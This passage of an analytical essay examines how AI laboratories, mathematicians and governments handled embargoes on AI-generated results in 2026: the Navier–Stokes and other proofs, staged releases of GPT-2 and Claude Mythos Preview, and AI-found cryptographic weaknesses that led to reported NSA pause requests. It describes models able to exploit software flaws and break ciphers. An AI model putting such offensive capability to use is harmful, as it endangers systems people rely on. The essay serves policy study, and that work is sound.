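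A shared release date would also have settled only part of the argument over credit. Both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Madrid. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta that the two were the heroes of the story. They learned of the result at the same time as everyone else, and Córdoba told Scientific American that they were "a little bit in shock".

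OpenAI first described the proof to journalists on a press call, before publishing it. Reporters could ask other mathematicians for comment, but those mathematicians had no proof to read. Buckmaster and Alpöge had already posted papers with Lean versions that anyone could check. OpenAI soon did the same, and said it would not claim the prize.

### Mathematicians ask for prompt release

Two days later the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the announcement a milestone but raised questions about authorship, credit and access to the tools. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that the real goal is understanding, for which solving problems is only a proxy. They also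 argued that companies harm mathematics when they use famous problems as a benchmark.

Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement by 22 September, according to Hairer's *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026). That is a large number for a small profession, but a count of endorsements cannot show how many mathematicians read the statement and disagreed.

OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, which published *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* on 21 September 2026. Its nine members include Martin Hairer, Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. According to the group's page, *Advisory Group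 on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, members take no payment and have no decision-making power at any company.

The group's first task was to advise on a release that OpenAI had already begun. On 21 September OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had also resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it gave no details. It said the pace of progress had surprised its mathematicians, who were discussing how best to inform the field and help it "prepare and adapt". Whatever its motives, OpenAI gained publicity for the results without showing any evidence, and it kept the proofs under an embargo that it controlled and that had no end date.

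Hairer joined AGMAI although he thought companies might ignore its advice or use it for publicity. He acknowledged that nine people could not represent a field with such a wide range of opinions, but thought that mathematicians who refused to say how companies should behave would be in a weak position to complain afterwards. Jerome Buzzi, replying to Hairer's post, doubted the value of advising companies that could easily have hired academics if they cared about academic standards. OpenAI already employed mathematicians, but other mathematicians would not accept their advice as independent.

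AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI laboratories should release results, and more than 600 replied in about a week. On 29 September, it published its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), writing that "a clear plurality" of respondents supported them. A plurality can be less than half, and respondents chose whether to reply. If 30% of mathematicians held a view and were five times as likely as the rest to reply, they would send 68% of the replies. The survey is therefore good evidence of which objections mathematicians have, but weak evidence of how many share them.

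AGMAI recommended that laboratories release significant results "as soon as possible". A mathematician who fully understands a proof should post a paper, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody yet understands the proof, the laboratory should search the literature for earlier uses of the same ideas, cite them, and produce a readable paper. It should then deposit the paper in a scholarly repository that no AI laboratory controls, and publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost. AGMAI also wanted a Lean version of each proof, unless producing one would delay the release too long.

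A laboratory that releases many results at once should explain how it chose the problems and report how many similarly difficult problems its models failed to solve. This would partly make up for the lack of a registry, although readers would have to trust the laboratory's count. "As soon as possible" is also hard to enforce because it sets no deadline.

AGMAI's strongest request was for AI laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use. This would pause the testing rather than embargo the results, and if laboratories agreed, they would produce far fewer results whose timing anyone could dispute.

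The Olympiad's organisers had wanted companies to wait, while AGMAI wanted them to publish quickly, because delay had different effects in the two cases. Nobody needed an AI model's answers to six contest problems that students had already solved, and those students would have the public's attention for only a few days. An unpublished proof of an open problem can waste the time of everyone still working on it, including doctoral students who are counting on it for a thesis. OpenAI's announcement of 21 September made this worse in one respect, since mathematicians now knew that a machine had solved more than 100 of their problems but could not easily tell whether theirs was among them.

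### The release of 6 October

OpenAI published the results 15 days after disclosing that they existed. In its post, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says that AGMAI's advice informed the release. The repository contained more than 700 files, but Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, counts 377 results, presumably because some results came with several files.

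| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Use a repository that no AI laboratory controls | Used its own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Published 10 summaries |
| Estimate the cost of each result | Published estimates; the average was equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive service |
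| Provide Lean versions as far as possible | Provided many and promised more |
| Report how many comparable problems the models failed to solve | Published statistics on attempted problems |
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Said it was important to continue |

AGMAI evidently influenced how OpenAI presented the results, but OpenAI continued the practice AGMAI objected to most. OpenAI said it continued because testing internal models helps it develop tools for scientists, and that it was working to release the model responsibly. The estimates of computing time weaken this argument for holding results back in the meantime. If the average proof needs only about three hours of computing, mathematicians can find many of the same proofs in an afternoon once they have the model, so OpenAI could control the timing only because it alone had the model.

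The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) called the release of so many files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It also accused the company of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the group's central premise, which is close to what Hairer had feared.

Some of these criticisms conflict. AGMAI wanted results published quickly, but a company with hundreds of unpublished proofs can do this only by releasing many at once. OpenAI could have avoided a mass release by publishing each proof as the model found it, but mathematicians would still have had to absorb hundreds of them within about six weeks. No release date would have addressed the association's deeper objection that mathematicians had not asked for this work at all.

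### Three results and three plans

On 26 October OpenAI tried another approach. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three results from different fields:

- a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture, a geometric problem about the space needed to turn a needle;
- a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that certain logic puzzles take exponentially longer to solve as they get bigger;
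- a proof that certain theories of particle physics exist as consistent mathematical objects, including the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together.

OpenAI described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that scientists would need to turn into understanding, and said it did not seek academic credit for them. Before the announcement, it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", each organising a group to study one of the results. The shepherds advised a different release plan for each result. OpenAI published the local smoothing proof, with a Lean version, eight days after its model found it. It also posted the paper on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, dated 25 October. The physicists decided to hold their material back and write it up themselves.

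This let outsiders decide when to publish, which OpenAI had not done in September. But OpenAI chose the outsiders, and it acknowledged that its choice affected who got involved first and left some people better informed than others. Pearl compared the plan, taken to extremes, to the warlord in *Mad Max: Fury Road* doling out water to a thirsty crowd.

Rivals were working on the same problems. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) shows that Anthropic also had a disproof of the hypothesis by 7 November. If OpenAI's shepherds had advised several months of private study, Anthropic could have announced first.

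### The physicists' embargo

David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in California, chaired a committee of five physicists and mathematicians that took charge of the physics result. The institute published the *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*. The committee began with the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the basis of modern particle physics. Proving that the theory exists is one part of another Millennium Prize problem.

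On 3 November the committee expected to release the Lean proof the following week, after checking that the definitions matched the ones physicists and mathematicians normally use. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the committee promised a full day's notice of any release. This is a simple way to give everyone outside the committee the same start. However, the committee gave no firm end date, and it kept some of OpenAI's material private until 25 November, 30 days after the announcement.

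The check found problems that a computer could not have caught. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on. They concluded that a group like theirs should hold material for "a short, fixed period" and then release it with an explanation of what it does and does not establish.

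This is the best evidence from these cases that a headline result can benefit from an embargo, but it does not show that the check had to be private. According to Pearl, after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, outside readers noticed that the Lean version seemed to verify a weaker statement than the written one. Hundreds of specialists might have found the weakness in the Yang–Mills theorem faster than five people and their helpers, although someone would still have had to compile the specialists' findings into a reliable report.

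The embargo also covered only the proof. OpenAI had announced the result on 26 October, so the press could repeat the claim for a month while most experts could not read the proof. To stop an overstated claim from spreading, OpenAI would have had to delay the announcement as well. It may have chosen not to because it would have lost a month of publicity and risked losing the result to a rival.

Holding the material back conflicted with AGMAI's principle of releasing results as soon as possible, and the committee acknowledged "a good deal of controversy" over its decision. It still thought a brief check was worthwhile, but decided that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. It wanted physicists to discuss the question openly, preferably under a professional society, and said that until then it would not delay any release. On 25 November it published everything it still held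 from OpenAI, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it knew about.

The committee has also offered to review other researchers' work on Yang–Mills theory and has received several submissions. Those researchers can publish whenever they like, so the committee could not have stopped one of them from announcing a proof first.

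## Case studies: AI capabilities withheld as dangerous

Most of the mathematical proofs of 2025 and 2026 posed no danger, but AI companies have also withheld results they thought attackers could use. OpenAI decided on its own how long to wait in 2019, but by the end of 2026 the NSA was helping to make such decisions.

### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue text fluently enough that OpenAI worried people would use it to produce fake news and spam. OpenAI published a paper describing the method and released the smallest of four versions, but withheld the other three. It released one in May, another in August, and the largest on 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement. In the meantime, it worked with outside researchers to study how convincing the model's text was and how to detect it.

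Others could repeat the work using the published method. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a copy and planned to release it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own full-size version. They estimated that anyone could reproduce it for about $50,000 in computing. The embargo on the largest model was therefore largely ineffective after six months.

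When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This does not show whether the delay helped, because attackers may have had little use for the model, in which case an immediate release would have done no harm either.

### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it first gave access to large organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 others that build or maintain important software. These organisations could look for flaws in their own products before attackers had a comparable model.

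Anthropic immediately published the model's test scores and details of a few flaws that maintainers had already fixed, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. It withheld the model and the details of the unfixed flaws, which made up more than 99% of those found.

*Fortune* had already reported on the model in late March, after Anthropic left a draft announcement where anyone could read it. Anthropic lost control over the timing of its announcement, but the leak did not give attackers the model. Staged release has this advantage over an embargo on a method, which a single leaked document can end.

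Critics said the warning also served as advertising, as they had said about GPT-2, and several of the first organisations to get access were large potential customers. AISLE, a security company that had found a flaw in OpenSSL before Anthropic did, reported that small, cheap models could recognise flaws Anthropic had publicised. But AISLE had first picked out the relevant code for the models, and finding that code is much of the work of finding a flaw.

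The UK government's AI Security Institute, which had nothing to sell, provided better evidence. It found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The warning may still have been good marketing, but it described a real capability, which readers could not have known without independent testing.

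### A conclusion without its evidence

An outside assessment is less convincing when the assessor cannot publish its evidence. On 5 November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up.

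METR told readers how important the missing evidence was, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, so readers know how far the conclusion depends on trusting METR. But they cannot judge whether the redactions were necessary. Anthropic had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to remove evidence that would speed up a race between companies, since it would also help Anthropic's competitors. A fixed date for lifting the redactions would help, because the evidence will be worth less to competitors once they have caught up.

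### Two sets of cryptographic findings

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic had two unpublished sets of findings about cryptography. It published one, the lattice papers, on 30 November. Anthropic and OpenAI are still withholding the other, which concerns cryptography that the internet uses today. The public heard about them two days apart, and many people confused them.

Most internet traffic relies on RSA or on elliptic-curve cryptography, which does similar jobs with shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could break both. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian US standards, has therefore adopted "post-quantum" replacements, the main ones based on lattices. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an executive order in June gave US agencies until 2035 to finish switching, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems.

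Companies and officials have confirmed some of what happened next. The rest comes from people whom reporters did not name.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From summer | AI companies privately tell the US government about their progress in cryptography | Unnamed sources; Anthropic and OpenAI confirm the reports but not the dates |
| October | Anthropic suspends cryptography research | One unnamed source |
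| November | Google almost stops its own | Unnamed sources |
| 16 November | Anthropic gives its lattice results to outside cryptographers | On the record |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes the lattice papers | On the record |
| 2 December | US agencies warn of discoveries affecting cryptography in use | Official statements |
| 3 December | A British official confirms the discovery | On the record |
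| 3 December | The press reports that the NSA asked companies to pause their research | Unnamed sources |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI say that they found the weaknesses | Joint statement |
| 6 December | The press reports that the NSA secretly reviews unreleased models | Unnamed sources |
| 7 December | The press reports that the NSA is weighing rules for cryptography research | Unnamed sources |

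*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives the fullest account of the private talks but does not name any participants. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and this stayed secret for months.

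### The lattice papers

Anthropic's handling of the lattice results was closer to ordinary coordinated disclosure. It shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a 21-member group that advises on how to disclose a break and tell the people it affects. It also told the US government. The embargo lasted two weeks, and the papers came out the day it ended, along with an outside assessment of them.

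CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, at the sizes people use, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. The attack matters mainly because it shows that scaling up the standards would increase their security against quantum computers much more slowly than experts had believed. CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography.

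Even under this embargo, outsiders could tell that something was coming. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported CIRG's launch on 29 November, when the group's website listed only a "forthcoming statement". A permanent group that also reviewed harmless results would reveal less by announcing an upcoming publication.

### The warnings of 2 December

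Two days after the lattice papers appeared, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some systems in use. It said these discoveries, alongside quantum computing, presented "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

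On the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said in a calmer joint statement that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then issued a statement backing a faster transition.

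None of these statements made clear whether the warning referred to the lattice papers. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that it concerned a separate discovery, which was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He saw "no immediate threat" and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC had learned of the discovery through classified channels, and Whitehouse said that questions about why the details were secret were "for NSA". This suggests that the NSA had by then become an embargo holder, whatever the companies might have chosen on their own.

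NIST (2026) published its only statement late that afternoon. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards, urged organisations to switch to them faster and promised an earlier date for retiring the old standards. NIST did not say which algorithms the private findings affected, and its assessment seemed to cover only the published research.

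The assessments can all be true because attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a working attack. Suppose a hospital needs three years to replace its encryption, and its records must stay private for ten years after that. An attack developed within the next thirteen years will expose some of those records. The hospital should therefore start replacing its encryption now, even if nobody can carry out the attack today.

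The agencies also had different audiences. The NSA wrote for operators of classified and military networks, which foreign intelligence services have the most reason to attack. The joint statement was for everyone, and it ruled out a threat that was both "immediate and widespread" but did not exclude a narrower one. Britain kept its existing timetable, with the most important systems due to switch by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse said the deadlines "aren't optional" and the NCSC advised "urgent action".

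Readers had to work out for themselves that the warning had nothing to do with the lattice papers. A sentence saying so would have prevented much of the confusion without helping an attacker, but the companies didn't publish one until three days later. They may have had little time to prepare an explanation if, as VandeHei reports, the NSA went public sooner than they had anticipated, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work.

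### What outsiders worked out

Cryptographers began guessing within hours. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, compared the NSA's new guidance with its earlier recommendations. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", while RSA might be safe enough as a stopgap. He also thought the attack ran on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would be no great threat without better quantum computers, and the NSA had reported no progress on those.

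The first part of the inference is plausible but uncertain. The guidance told operators to find and remove several methods, some of which websites and cryptocurrencies use. But Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not say anyone had weakened these methods, and that it does not currently approve any of them for the networks in question. Part of the list may restate old policy.

Soghoian reports that Bruce Schneier later added to a blog post that a reliable source had described P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, as broken. Schneier also warned, according to Soghoian, that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. The best publicly known attack on such a curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if someone found an attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is 268 million times faster, even though a machine performing a billion billion steps a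 second would still need about 40,000 years to complete it.

People inside the embargo also added to the speculation. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, wrote that his company had been briefed on "something" and that it was "a big deal". He advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) records that he then backed away from this advice and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Press reports said the findings had not broken RSA-2048, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

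Prince did not publish the method, so this was at most a partial breach of secrecy. Still, what he disclosed narrowed the search for outsiders, and it came from a named source they knew to be informed. Soghoian understands that academic cryptographers who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. Journals also punish reporters who break embargoes by cutting off their access. This threat is weaker against a company like Cloudflare, which the government needs to reach because so many websites depend on it.

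The details of Kaminsky's DNS flaw leaked 13 days after the public warning. The method behind the cryptographic weaknesses has not leaked, but informed outsiders had a fairly specific theory about the target on the first day. The NSA could hardly avoid this, because naming the weak algorithms would have shown attackers where to look, and saying nothing about them would have left defenders unsure what to replace first. Experts could draw conclusions from the guidance, but it was too vague to help most other people.

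The uncertainty also affected markets. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while cybersecurity shares soared. Bitcoin uses a 256-bit elliptic curve to prove who owns its coins, so investors had a reason to worry about Valsorda's theory. Some owners acted on the warning within hours, moving 50 bitcoin to newer address formats from each of four wallets that had been inactive since the network's first year, according to a report that Tsai quotes. Anyone briefed in November could have sold before prices fell, although there is no public evidence that anyone did.

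### The statement of 5 December

On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found the weaknesses. The White House promoted their statement online along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the administration's AI task force. Caputo and colleagues describe this as an attempt to avoid repeating the week's "chaotic rollout". An unnamed US official told them that bank accounts were not "being drained" and that people did not need to hoard food.

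The companies confirmed some facts and kept back related details.

| What they disclosed | What they withheld |
|---|---|
| Each company found weaknesses while testing unreleased models | When each found them, and whether they found the same ones |
| The weaknesses are in the mathematics of cryptography that protects the internet | Which algorithms, and how much easier an attack becomes |
| The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers | The methods, and whether an attack needs a quantum computer |
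| They promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when" | When they told it, and what it asked for |
| They will finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 | When, or whether, they will publish the findings |

The disclosed facts are useful to defenders, who now know that the replacements are sound and that two companies with inside knowledge think the danger justifies bringing forward a project that was several years away. Unlike the NSA's warning, the statement also separated the secret findings from the published ones.

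However, outsiders can do little to check it. Whitehouse's remark that the discovery is "valid" is the best confirmation from a named person outside the companies and the US government. CIRG has assessed the lattice papers, but no independent group has published an assessment of the other findings. Several cryptographers could do this without naming the algorithms by reading the proofs under embargo and reporting whether they agree that there is no immediate threat.

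The embargo also has no public end date, although CERT/CC would require one. An open-ended promise is understandable when defenders need years to replace a cipher, but setting a date to review the decision would commit the companies to more than they have promised so far.

In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) notes that the companies' statement leaves unclear whether the weaknesses only undermine some assumptions behind the standards or break the standards completely. Johnson reads the statement as strong evidence that the companies do not expect a break soon. They had an obvious interest in calming people, but a mid-2027 deadline for their own systems would be reckless if they expected the method to become practical within weeks.

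### The requested pause

The *New York Times* reported on 3 December, according to Faisal's summary, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit future work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and dated the request to some weeks earlier, before rumours spread that Anthropic had broken RSA. None of the three organisations had confirmed or denied the report when Faisal wrote.

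In a Reuters story published by The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, two unnamed people said Google had also paused. One of them said Anthropic had been "in a holding pattern" since October. VandeHei reports that the government asked the companies to pause but that it is unclear whether all of them did. Several reporters may have relied on the same few officials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

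If Anthropic did stop in October, it could still publish the lattice papers in November, since it may have finished the research earlier. The NSA seems to have made two separate requests of the companies, to stop looking for weaknesses and to keep quiet about those they had found. In their joint statement, the companies mention consultation about disclosure but not a pause. They also argue that testing models for cryptographic ability before release gives defenders more time. They add that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too, which Johnson reads as pushing back against restrictions on American companies.

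### The rules the NSA is weighing

The Reuters sources said the NSA was considering three further restrictions and had shared them with AI companies:

- people in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work;
- companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms;
- the NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-assisted code-breaking.

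Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant these measures as formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. The second measure is partly in place, since Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could also prevent a defender from using the models to test a product.

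A clearance requirement would be unusual. Employees of private companies often need clearances for secret government work, but the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. US clearances normally go only to citizens, and CIRG's members include cryptographers at institutions in Singapore, Germany, France and Switzerland. A strict rule would probably exclude some people who helped the public understand the lattice papers.

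After a first look, a finding would still reach the public eventually, but the NSA might prefer to exploit a weakness that everyone else would want to fix, because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. The government weighs these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Soghoian argues that this process is biased towards secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the new weaknesses, which nobody without access to classified information can answer.

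A deadline like the 60 days in Adleman's 1980 grant would reduce this problem. Without one, the NSA could turn its first look into an indefinite embargo by not replying.

VandeHei reports that the NSA already examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them. He says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which he likens to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of as "smart, proactive thinking". He does not name the models or give the reasons, and no other outlet had confirmed his report by the time Reuters described the proposed rules. If the report is accurate, the government already embargoes some AI capabilities, and outsiders cannot audit the embargo because they do not know which models the NSA has stopped.

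### Altman and Goldwasser on who should decide

In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, Sam Altman defended government control of code-breaking research, which he called a "huge national security issue". He called encryption a special case because the government had such a strong interest in it. He thought the government had rightly claimed the power to decide how companies did the work and "who sees what when".

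The argument for this is that a company lacks the information and authority to weigh the risks. It does not know which foreign networks use a weak cipher, what other countries can already do or how fast the military can replace its equipment. A company deciding alone is also subject to the unilateralist's curse. Altman also stands to gain something from the arrangement, since a large company can obtain clearances and manage government reviews more easily than a start-up.

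Goldwasser wants closer cooperation between AI laboratories, security agencies and academic cryptographers, but only over disclosure. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so restricting those attempts would remove the reason for trust. Goldwasser's example is the lattice papers, which revealed no practical attack and left schemes based on unstructured lattices as secure as before, a useful thing to know when choosing a replacement. Researchers also need to know how fast attacks are improving to choose long enough keys.

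Anthropic and OpenAI quoted Goldwasser in their joint statement the day before Altman's interview aired. Both positions would let the government influence when a dangerous finding becomes public, but they differ on whether the government should also influence who looks for such findings.

Whether a pause helps depends largely on how adversaries would get the result. If they would find it through their own research, a pause by American companies gives them time to catch up while defenders learn nothing new. If they would steal it from an American laboratory, as the officials in VandeHei's account fear, a pause leaves them less to steal. Better security at the laboratories would address the theft without stopping the research, and Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. A pause makes the most sense as a short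 measure while laboratories improve their security.

### How long such a secret can last

OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses within "recent months", but they have not said whether they found the same one. Finding the same weakness twice would suggest that others will soon find it too. But if OpenAI found a problem in one algorithm and Anthropic found another elsewhere, no known party has yet rediscovered either result, although the two discoveries would suggest that there are more weaknesses to find.

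Even knowing the dates would not allow a precise estimate of how long rediscovery usually takes. If both companies did find the same weakness, 60 days apart, and rediscovery happens at a constant rate, that single gap is consistent, at 90% confidence, with an average wait of anything from 20 days to more than three years.

The time defenders need is better known. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish by the middle of 2027, the British deadline for the most important systems is the end of 2030, and some US agencies have until 2035. If another party would take a year on average to find the weakness, the chance that nobody has found it is 57% at the end of June 2027 and 2% at the end of 2030. If the average is five years, the chances are 89% and 44%. The embargo could therefore protect the companies that found the weaknesses but end too soon for many organisations that have to wait for new equipment.

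The true rate is also likely to rise as more people get comparable models, and Valsorda's analysis suggests where they might look. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing a rumour about a rival, although finding an attack on a cipher may be harder. A pause can slow the three American companies that reportedly agreed to it, and safeguards can slow their customers, but neither applies to a foreign laboratory with its own model or to an intelligence service that would keep its success secret.

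An embargo helps least with messages that someone has already recorded. New encryption protects future messages, but the recorded copies will become readable once the attack is available, so an embargo protects them only if it keeps the attack secret until their contents no longer matter. The most useful thing defenders can do during the delay is to stop sending sensitive messages under the old ciphers. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, so automatic software updates have made this change for much of the public.

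## Who can set and enforce an AI embargo: laws, agreements and proposals

The NSA reportedly asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research in 2026. It is unclear whether the agency could have ordered them to keep their findings secret, because no US statute gives officials a general power to decide when a private company releases its research. An embargo therefore has to rely on reporting laws, voluntary agreements, older secrecy powers or private contracts, most of which exist for other purposes.

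### A proposal for warning defenders

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which O'Brien and colleagues published in June 2024, is the most developed plan for handling dangerous capability results. It describes an imaginary case in which a company, partway through training a model, finds that the model has become much better at attacking the computers behind essential services such as electricity. The company reports this to a federal coordinator, a small office that sorts reports by type of danger. The coordinator passes the report to a working group of defenders led by the federal cybersecurity agency, which checks the result and alerts the National Security Council. The company tightens its security, and agencies then use the model to find and patch flaws. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect.

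In another hypothetical case, academics testing a biological design tool discover the danger. They tell the developer, which must tell the coordinator if reporting is mandatory. If the developer does not report it, the academics can tell the coordinator themselves.

Evidence of a capability is enough to start the process, even without an accident. O'Brien and colleagues do not specify how strong the evidence must be. They suggest that a standards body define levels of response such as "track", "attend" and "act", borrowed from a system for ranking software flaws. They expect 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies, and estimate that a staff of 15 could handle them for about $8 million.

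O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to require developers to report, with deadlines and penalties for missing or inaccurate reports. Independent researchers would report voluntarily. Companies would choose whether to write response plans and work with the defenders. The coordinator would have no power to stop a company from publishing.

The plan also lacks the last step of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which is telling the public. It is meant to give defenders "maximal time" before the public learns of a capability, but it sets no date for disclosure and requires nobody to disclose. CERT/CC can publish a flaw after 45 days even if the vendor has done nothing, whereas a working group could hold a capability report forever.

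Ding's later model of competing laboratories supports confidential reporting, but only if rivals never learn of the reports. O'Brien and colleagues count other AI companies among the defenders, partly so that those companies can check their own models for the same capability. A company that reports first could therefore show its rivals how far ahead it is.

The proposal built on a 2023 executive order that made companies report some test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced the reporting requirement.

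### What companies have to report

The newest US arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on each model, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members who receive the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

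In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They aim to hold the first board reviews by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

State laws have more force. California's SB 53 followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The compute threshold is easy to check, but it can miss a capable model trained with less compute. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely resembles SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has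 also enacted a law on safety plans and incident reporting.

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based. A voluntary code of practice gives the makers of the most capable models a recognised way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has refused.

| | White House Accord | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
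|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The six signatories | Developers above the computing threshold | Large developers above a similar threshold | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| What | Findings of the safety teams and auditors | Safety incidents, risks from internal use, and a summary of risk tests | Safety incidents and similar summaries | Serious incidents and a risk report on each model |
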